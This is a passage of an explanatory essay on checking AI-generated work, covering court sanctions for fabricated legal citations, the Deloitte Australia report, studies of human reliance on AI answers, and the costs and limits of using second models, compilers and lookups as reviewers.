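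On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the filings and a Mississippi lawyer signed as *local counsel*. Courts often require local counsel, who are supposed to make sure that out-of-state lawyers follow the local rules. One local lawyer had discussed the substance of the drafts with her co-counsel but never looked at the citations. The other had let his co-counsel add his signature to documents he had not read. Neither knew that the drafts came partly from AI.

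The city's lead lawyer did not verify the output of her firm's research software, although she was a partner and the firm's policy required it. An outside designer had built the software to cover the states where the firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. The lead lawyer on the other side had no such policy and told the court she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Judge Sharion Aycock did not believe her. Two months after apologising at the hearing, that lawyer filed two more documents with non-existent authorities, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

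Aycock fined the two drafters $3,500 and $2,500 and barred them from the district for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case. The clients lost their trial date and had 60 days to find new lawyers.

In November, a magistrate judge in a Delaware federal case was more lenient with local counsel, who said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found violations by all three lawyers but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. Sparing local counsel seems fair to someone with almost no time to read, but it also makes signing late drafts less risky. The drafter sets the timetable, so a firm that wants a real second check needs an internal deadline a day or two before the court's.

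In a similar case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, a New York lawyer asked her local co-counsel to sign and file a memorandum that neither had checked. In Kansas, a judge imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had taken responsibility for a brief and $3,000 fines on each of two lawyers at another firm, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). In each of these cases, the second signature implied that a second lawyer had read the filing, when that lawyer had not.

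### Corrected briefs that were still wrong

The plaintiff's lawyers in a Nevada lawsuit against several brothels did not check their filings carefully, even after the defence had caught errors. A local lawyer had used AI to write a motion for the plaintiff. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an advocacy group, also represented her. The defence identified false quotations and non-existent sources in the motion. The plaintiff's reply contained more misquotations, and the amended motion still relied on a case that does not exist and on a real one that does not address the point. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) quotes at length from the ruling by Judge Andrew Gordon.

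Six NCOSE lawyers were on the case. Both the local lawyer and one of the six said the NCOSE team was supposed to double-check the citations. But the team had not read the opposing brief that listed the errors. Gordon ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the defence's legal fees for the dispute.

A corrected filing can still contain the original errors. In January 2026, lawyers at Richards, Layton & Finger filed a brief in a Delaware state case after revising it with an AI tool. Their opponents reported false citations and quotations, and the firm filed a corrected version the next day. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the lawyers had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. One was that company leaders' financial interests almost always match the company's. The brief cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for this, but that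 case is about using company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle.

The lawyer who signed blamed a paralegal's review, and Will replied that nobody can delegate this duty. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) dates Will's final ruling to 13 November. She fined the lawyer $2,500 but not the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

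The correction took a day because the people making it treated the problem as one of punctuation. An invented quotation usually means that nobody took the claim from the source, so the claim needs checking too. If the source does not support it, the only honest correction is to find another source or delete the sentence.

### Deloitte Australia's report

Consultants have made the same mistake. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients, and published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor he knew of with a book that did not exist. The book's supposed subject was outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

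That October, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and that a corrected version of the report disclosed the team's use of a generative AI model. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

Lawyers often defend themselves by arguing that the point was right even if the citation was not. Judges have little patience with this argument. Gordon relied on *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers, for the rule that it does not matter whether other cases support the point, because the lawyer should have cited those cases. When the city's lawyer in Mississippi made the argument, Aycock called it a "stroke of pure luck", borrowing the phrase from an Alabama judge.

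Rudge also objected that Deloitte had replaced some of the false references with several new ones each, which suggested to him that the original claims had not come from any particular source. A client cannot tell from the corrected report whether the consultants drew their conclusions from the evidence or looked for evidence afterwards.

### Experiments on people who use AI answers

Controlled studies help explain why trained people miss errors they could find in a few minutes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

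Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions and a model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers. This supports designs that put a link or a passage beside each claim, although the sources cited in a brief may be fabricated.

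Warnings have mixed effects. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic and estimation questions, then see a model's advice and answer again. The researchers added a disclaimer, highlighted uncertain parts or gave the advice less directly. These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice but generally no better at telling good advice from bad. A banner saying that AI can make mistakes does not help a lawyer choose which of 30 citations to open.

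A warning about one particular answer can work better. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with a model's help. When the model's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. This only works if the model expresses doubt when its answer is likely to be wrong, which many models do not do reliably.

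There is less evidence on time pressure. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. However, estimating from an image takes seconds, while a lawyer who gets a brief an hour before the deadline does not have time to read 30 cases, no matter how alert they are.

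Requiring the approver to do something before approving looks more promising. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs such as making people decide for themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. Among the 199 participants, those who used these designs followed wrong recommendations less often than those who simply received an explanation with each one. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most. A program that keeps the "approve" button locked until the reviewer has opened every source would work on a similar principle, and reviewers would probably dislike it too. They could still open the sources without reading them, so it would be better to have them mark the supporting passage.

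Most participants in these experiments had little to lose from a wrong answer. Lawyers have much more at stake, which should make them more careful, but they also have more documents to read and other work waiting.

### Developers who distrust code and don't always check it

Developers who distrust AI-generated code do not always check it. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey* (2026) of more than 1,100 developers, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar paid for the survey and sells tools that check code, so it benefits from a gap between the two figures. Developers also reported their own habits, and people are more likely to exaggerate their diligence than to understate it.

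Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers found a similar level of distrust, with 46% distrusting the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusting it. The company's question-and-answer site competes with chatbots, but it also sells data to AI developers, so it could benefit from either trust or distrust of AI. Two thirds of respondents complained of answers that were almost right. These answers take the most work to review, because a program that fails at once can be rejected without careful reading.

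The gap in Sonar's figures may be partly reasonable. A developer might skip the check on a throwaway script and read every line of a payment system. But the survey does not show whether developers choose this way or simply check less when they are busy.

### What checking costs

Checking uses up some of the time the agent saved. Imagine a brief that cites 20 cases and takes a lawyer six hours to research and write. With an agent, the lawyer spends one hour giving instructions and editing the draft, which saves 300 minutes. Looking up whether the 20 cases exist takes about 20 minutes, and reading enough of them to confirm the quotations and the points they are cited for takes about another 200.

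| Check on 20 citations | Minutes spent checking | Minutes still saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 |
| Look up each case | 20 | 280 |
| Look up each case and read the relevant part | 220 | 80 |

A full check uses up most of the time the agent saves. A lawyer working by hand reads the cases as part of the research, while the agent's user has to read them afterwards, when the brief already looks finished.

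Suppose a false citation takes the lawyer 60 hours of explanations, corrections and hearings. The 20-minute lookup is worth doing if it prevents this in at least one brief in 180, and the 200 minutes of reading only if they prevent it in at least one in 18. A lawyer who expects trouble in one brief in 50 would therefore do the lookup, skip the reading, and sometimes cite real cases that do not support the argument. This calculation counts only the lawyer's own time, and leaves out the judge's time, the opponent's fees and the client's lost trial date. Fines and fee awards are meant to make the lawyer take some of these losses into account.

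People can also easily overestimate how much time AI saves. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 experienced software developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. On the AI-assisted tasks, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is no guide to current agents, but people may well still overestimate the time agents save, and therefore the time left for checking.

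Rare errors make careful checking harder to sustain. If one brief in 50 contains an error, a lawyer who files one brief a week will go about a year between errors, and each uneventful week makes the check feel less necessary. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found a related effect when they asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Searching an image is quite different from reading a brief, but if the effect carries over, better agents would be harder to supervise because their mistakes are rarer.

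Automatic flags can direct approvers to the most likely errors. But when errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, and an approver who has dismissed twenty of them may dismiss the next one without checking it.

### Who answers for the error

American courts hold the person who signed a filing responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signer certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe existing law supports the filing's legal arguments or that there is a serious argument for changing the law. Good faith is no defence for failing to make that inquiry. Delaware's Court of Chancery has a similar rule, and Will described the signature as a certification, "not a procedural formality".

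There are good reasons to hold the signer responsible. The signer can open the cases, can refuse to file, and can find out more easily than the judge which tools the team used. If lawyers could pass the blame to a paralegal, a co-counsel or a software company, each would have a reason to leave the checking to somebody else. Courts can also order firms to pay enough to give them a reason to fund a proper review. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a Chicago case in which the court ordered a law firm to pay $49,500 and one of its lawyers $10,000 over 14 misrepresented points of law.

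The problem has persisted despite sanctions. Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. But lawyers used AI far more over this period, and courts looked harder for its errors. The number of cases might have risen faster without sanctions, and Robert's quarterly figures for all filers suggest that it has begun to fall.

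Some courts require an extra certification. Ontario requires lawyers to certify that they are satisfied every authority in their written argument is authentic. In the Delaware case *Dorsey v. Jones*, Magistrate Wright (2025) ordered a certification on the use of generative AI. The Kansas judge required one of the fined lawyers to file a certificate describing his firm's internal procedures. Other courts require lawyers and litigants to disclose that they used AI. *AI sanction cases archive* (2025) describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who broke such a rule and received only a warning.

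The best argument for a certificate is that it names a specific task. It is harder to sign the statement "I have confirmed that every case exists" absent-mindedly than to sign a filing, and a false statement is easier to punish. The certificate also tells people without a lawyer, who may never have heard of Rule 11, that they have to check their citations.

Critics reply that lawyers who ignore one certification can also ignore a second. Rule 11 already made every signature a certification, and the lawyers in Mississippi, Nevada and Delaware signed anyway. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed an AI certificate in 2023 but dropped it the next year after many lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the problem.

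Ben Green raises a broader objection to human approval in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look safer than they are. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits a support worker who has to approve 200 replies an hour better than a lawyer who chose the tool and could have read the cases. Local counsel who receives a brief minutes before the deadline is somewhere in between.

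Both sides could accept a certificate that is hard to complete without doing the work. Before deciding on a sanction, Will demanded that the lawyers provide a timeline of their AI use, list the databases they used, and say what instructions they gave the paralegal and whether a lawyer had compared the cited text with the source. A court could ask for some of this at filing, such as a link to each case and the passage that supports the point. A lawyer who had read the cases could supply these with little extra time, and a clerk could check a few entries at random. A lawyer could still have an agent fill in the form, but invented passages would be easy to find by searching the linked cases.

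Courts have also begun to expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics* quotes a Minneapolis court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not looked up an opponent's cases, which turned out not to exist. The court did not sanction him, but it objected to being "the last line of defense". Opposing lawyers have a motive to find mistakes, but their clients pay for the checking despite having done nothing wrong. At a minute per case, a client would pay for 20 minutes of a lawyer's time to check 20 citations.

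## A second model as reviewer, and what several checks achieve together

A second language model costs far less than a lawyer's time, so many teams have one review an agent's work before a person does, or instead of a person. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests that coding agents had submitted to GitHub since the start of 2024. AI products reviewed about 249,000 of them (8.8%). The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with a few thousand receiving both kinds of review. The true numbers are probably higher, because the count includes only reviews with a recognisable signature.

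### What the reviewer gets and what it is asked

Suppose a shoe shop's agent drafts a reply saying customers may return sale boots within 14 days for store credit. A reviewing model that sees only the draft can judge whether the reply is clear and consistent, but not whether the shop has such a rule. If the reviewer also gets the returns policy, it can look for the rule there. If it gets the log of tool calls, it can check whether the agent opened the policy.

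Extra material can mislead a reviewer too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found cases in which reviewing models trusted a misleading description of a code change. So it seems safer to give the reviewer the request, the sources and the tool results than the writer's account of what it did.

The wording of the reviewer's prompt also matters. One prompt in *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of code reviewers, tells the model to report only bugs it is certain of. Another tells it that its previous review probably missed important bugs. One would expect the first prompt to produce fewer false alarms and the second to find more real bugs.

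After the verdict, the software can show the reviewer's comments to a person, block the output, return it to the agent, or let the reviewer rewrite it. Rewriting is quick but turns a mistaken objection directly into a new error.

### OpenAI's critic models

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT quoted parts of the answer and commented on them. For most of the training data, contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write the kind of critique they ranked highly.

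CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. But it also reported more bugs that did not exist. When contractors started from its comments and edited them, they were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one. Later automated code reviewers have the same problem. The programs in the McAleese test were short, and the critic could not look through other files in a project.

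### The same conversation, a fresh copy and a different model

The simplest arrangement is to ask the agent to check its own work in the same conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an early study by Huang and colleagues in which models that tried to correct themselves without outside feedback became less accurate.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It showed models the same error either in their own output or as somebody else's, and most models corrected it less often when it was their own. This gap, which the paper calls a blind spot, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the gap by 89.3%, so the models could evidently recognise many of these errors but did not check for them.

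A fresh copy is the same model in a new conversation, without the history of how it wrote the output. Song compared review by a fresh copy with a self-check and with review by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The table gives the share of planted errors that an average review found, and the share of the review's findings that matched a planted error.

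| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation, repeated review | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh copy | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% |

On a combined score, only the repeated review differed significantly from the fresh copy, and it was worse. GPT-5.4's lead could be due to chance, or partly to language, because the texts were in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the automatic scoring may have undercounted what they found. The last column is probably too low for every reviewer, since the scoring counted real errors that nobody had planted as false alarms.

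Combining reviewers had a clearer effect. In one set of reviews, a fresh copy of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. Of the 94 it missed, a second fresh copy found 8 (9%) and GPT-5.4 found 29 (31%). However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped more because it is a better reviewer than because it is a different model. Combining models also helped in a small test on 12 news articles, where three reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors and adding three by Claude raised this to 86.0%.

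In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reviewer can rewrite the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer that could not run the code then returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Writer | Reviewer | Solved | Fixed by reviewer | Broken by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 106 | – | – |
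| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 104 | 26 | 5 |

As a reviewer, Claude improved GPT-5.5's work a great deal, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's work worse. Using a different model as reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee improvement, especially if it is weaker at the task than the writer. Claude alone solved about as many problems as GPT-5.5 with Claude as reviewer, at half the cost. A team that can afford the better model as a reviewer could first consider having it write the code.

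### Automatic code reviewers in 2026

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, collected 1,000 past changes to public projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and asked models to review the changes. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time. The researchers had chosen the changes so that human reviewers had originally caught half of the bugs. Together, Opus 5 and the human reviewers caught 82.1%.

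Results were up to 25.5% lower on the company's private code, where recognising the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The test also doesn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and nobody established how many of the other comments were correct.

In *OpenCodeReview* (2026), the paper's own reviewer found 12% to 20% of the known problems in a set of code changes, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched a known problem. The coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, found 23% to 29% of the problems, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one. Some of the unmatched comments may have been valid, so the match rates could understate how often the reviewers were right.

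Developers' responses are another indication of quality, though an ambiguous one. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit that had received a reply. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. By contrast, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that developers had marked as resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

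These results are less contradictory than they look. The study excluded more than nine in ten CodeRabbit comments because they got no reply, and developers may be more likely to reply when they object. A developer can also mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 67 the agent's suggestion was wrong, and in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose, a kind of false alarm that a reviewer without the project's history can't easily avoid.

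Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that maintainers merged 45.2% of agents' pull requests that only bots had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. The bot-reviewed pull requests may have been merged less often because nobody on the project cared about them, rather than because the reviews were poor.

### Why different models make the same mistakes

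Models from different companies learn from much of the same public writing, so they can share a misconception. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Among pairs that were both wrong, models from the same company were more likely to choose the same answer, and so were more accurate models.

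Some of this agreement comes from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at questions on which all 37 of its models were marked wrong and attributed some of the agreement to flaws in the test. If the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on a different one.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes to which such a panel is equivalent is

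effective votes = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*]

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous enough that people disagreed about them, so agreement may be more reliable on clearer questions.

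Choosing a reviewer from another model family also has limited benefit. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used the internal activity of 15 open models to estimate whether each treated a statement as true. Under one method of reading that activity, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for pairs within a family to 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false statements that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and under another method that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

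*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. An engineer ran four review tools on 146 pull requests, and 93.4% of the places flagged were each flagged by only one tool. Osmani concludes that teams should use tools that differ. The advice is reasonable, but many of the flags may have been false alarms, and different tools have little reason to raise the same false alarms. Measuring how much the tools complement each other would require knowing which real faults each one missed.

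### A reviewer with new evidence

*Marchetti v. Northgate Ferries* got into the luggage brief because it looks like a real case, and a reviewing model that only rereads the brief may accept it for the same reason. A search of court records does not depend on how the name looks. Its mistakes come from gaps in the database, which are unrelated to why the agent invented the case. A compiler likewise rejects `parseAnyDate` however natural the name sounds.

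Reviewers without records also raise false alarms about things they have not encountered. Song attributed 187 of the false alarms by GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models to the reviewer's own assumptions. In 136 of them, the reviewer claimed that a tool or feature did not exist, often because it was specific to Claude. Checking the documentation would have shown whether it existed.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) reports the largest test of what outside evidence adds. Ten coding agents worked through series of 20 requests on real software projects, with each request starting from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked every step. When models had to judge whether finished code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. The 71.9% for Opus 5 is not directly comparable, because Opus 5 could list several suspected bugs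 in code that always contained one, while a reviewer that must give a yes or no also has to recognise sound code.

On average, the agents completed 51% of the series on their own. They completed 59% when the software notified them after each failed request that verification had failed, without explaining why, and let them try one repair. However, the hidden tests came from the projects' own developers, and few companies have tests that good for work an agent has not yet done.

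A reviewer with access to tools may not use them well. Some models that checked citations raised more false alarms once they could search catalogues. In the Microsoft test, Opus 5 executed code in only 9.7% of its steps. A more reliable approach is to have ordinary software run the build and the lookups every time and give the reviewer the results.

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty. A first check catches 80% of the faults and leaves 10. If a second check also catches 80%, and its misses are independent of the first check's, it catches 8 of those 10 and leaves 2. If it catches only 30% of what the first check missed, 7 remain.

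Gorbett and colleagues give the formula that connects these cases. If the checks miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ* × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

With both shares at 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*.

| Correlation of misses | Caught by the second check, of the 10 left | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
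| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.625 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

The written verdicts of the model pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.25. At that level, two checks would miss twice as many faults as two independent checks would. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would catch less than one more fault in 50. Song's results suggest that the more pessimistic case is also realistic, since GPT-5.4 found only 31% of what Claude had missed.

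False alarms also accumulate. If each check wrongly flags 10% of sound outputs, the first flags 95 of the 950. The second flags 10% of the remaining 855, or about 86, bringing the total to about 180. If the checks are independent, 48 of about 228 flags are correct, or 21%, compared with 30% for the first check alone. A third check of the same kind could find at most 2 more faults and would flag another 77 sound outputs.

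A team can instead block an output only when both checks flag it. If the checks are independent, this catches 32 of the 50 faults with only about 10 false alarms. The 77% precision suits a conference deciding whom to accuse, but 18 faults get through.

If the second check were a compiler or an exact search for a quoted passage, the total would stay at about 95.

### Which check goes first

If any flag stops an output and nobody repairs anything between checks, the order of the checks affects the cost but not which faults get through. Cheap checks with near-certain results should therefore come first. Building a program often takes seconds, while a review by Claude Opus 5 in the Microsoft test took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. If 100 of 1,000 changes do not build, running the build first saves about $300 in reviews of code that the agent has to change anyway.

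Models are best kept for questions that no rule can settle, such as whether a court decision supports an argument or whether a deleted line removed a feature. People should review the cases where the model is uncertain or the checks disagree, and any output where a mistake would be serious. At five minutes each, the 228 flags in the example would take 19 hours to review, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 outputs. Even that may be too much if most flags are false, because people start to dismiss them.

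Osmani recommends matching the number of checks to the harm a mistake could do. A small change to a settings file gets an automatic style check and a glance. Code that handles payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and approval by a person responsible for that system.

Every block should come with a recorded reason. In the experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, agents repaired a tenth to a third of their failures when told only that verification had failed, and a quarter to a half when also told which test had failed. A reason also lets a person dismiss a false alarm quickly. If the team counts how often people overturn each kind of block, it can find the rules that cause the most unnecessary work.

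Repaired outputs need to go through the quick checks again. The extra repairs in that experiment raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of series in which an agent broke a previously passing test. Running tests after the review might also have caught many of the 13 working programs that GPT-5.5 broke.

Records of blocked outputs do not show what the checks missed, so somebody has to examine outputs that passed. If 7 faults remain among about 777 passed outputs, a random sample of 100 will contain about one, so a reliable estimate takes a lot of reading. A team can get an estimate faster by planting known faults, as OpenAI and Song did, but planted faults may differ from natural ones. OpenAI's inserted bugs were harder for people to find than the bugs ChatGPT produced by itself.

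### A published three-stage pipeline

GitHub's *Doublecheck*, an add-on for the assistant Copilot, combines several of these steps for written answers. A model first rereads the text, looks for contradictions and lists every checkable claim. It then searches the web for evidence for each one. Finally, it assumes the text contains errors and looks for typical signs of fabrication, such as very specific figures without a source.

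Each claim gets one of five ratings: verified, plausible, unverified, disputed or fabrication risk. The report includes links, and the user decides what to do. "Verified" means only that the search found a supporting source, which may be wrong or misread. A claim may be "unverified" just because the source is behind a paywall.

The web search is an important strength of the design because it brings in evidence the writer may not have had. But the same type of model may have written the text and may run all three stages, so GitHub warns that the stages can share that model's biases. GitHub also says the tool greatly reduces the time needed to find doubtful claims, but it gives no measurement of this and no detection or false-positive rate, so the tool's benefit is still unknown.

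### Three outputs from draft to release

Suppose the luggage brief cites *Marchetti v. Northgate Ferries*, and uses Dana Whitlock's article as evidence that ferry companies pay most claims. A lookup finds no *Marchetti*, so the software returns the brief with that reason, and the agent substitutes a real case. Whitlock's article passes the lookup, but a reviewing model with the full text finds the 40% figure and flags the sentence. The lawyer corrects the sentence and reads the new case. The brief could still be wrong if a later court has overturned that case and nobody consults a citator. It could also omit a decision that favours the other side, which a check of the brief's own citations will not find.

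The shoe shop's software requires a passage from the returns policy for every rule in a reply. The agent has none for its 14-day rule, so the software sends the draft back. The new draft quotes the policy's clause that customers may return unworn shoes within 30 days for a refund, and applies it to the sale boots. An exact search finds the clause in the policy. The reviewing model reads the whole policy, finds no exception for sale goods and passes the reply. But the staff have refused refunds on sale goods for years without writing this down. The customer receives a promise that the shop did not mean to make, unless the software sends every question about sale goods to a person.

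After a compiler error, the agent replaces `parseAnyDate` with `parseDate`. The program, which reads dates from a spreadsheet, then builds and passes the team's test, which expects 3 March 2021. The reviewing model compares the change with the request and flags that the agent removed a warning about unreadable rows, which the maintainer restores. However, the spreadsheet puts the day first, and `parseDate` expects the month first. The test can't detect this because 03/03/2021 is the same date either way, but a customer who enters 04/03/2021 for 4 March will get 3 April.
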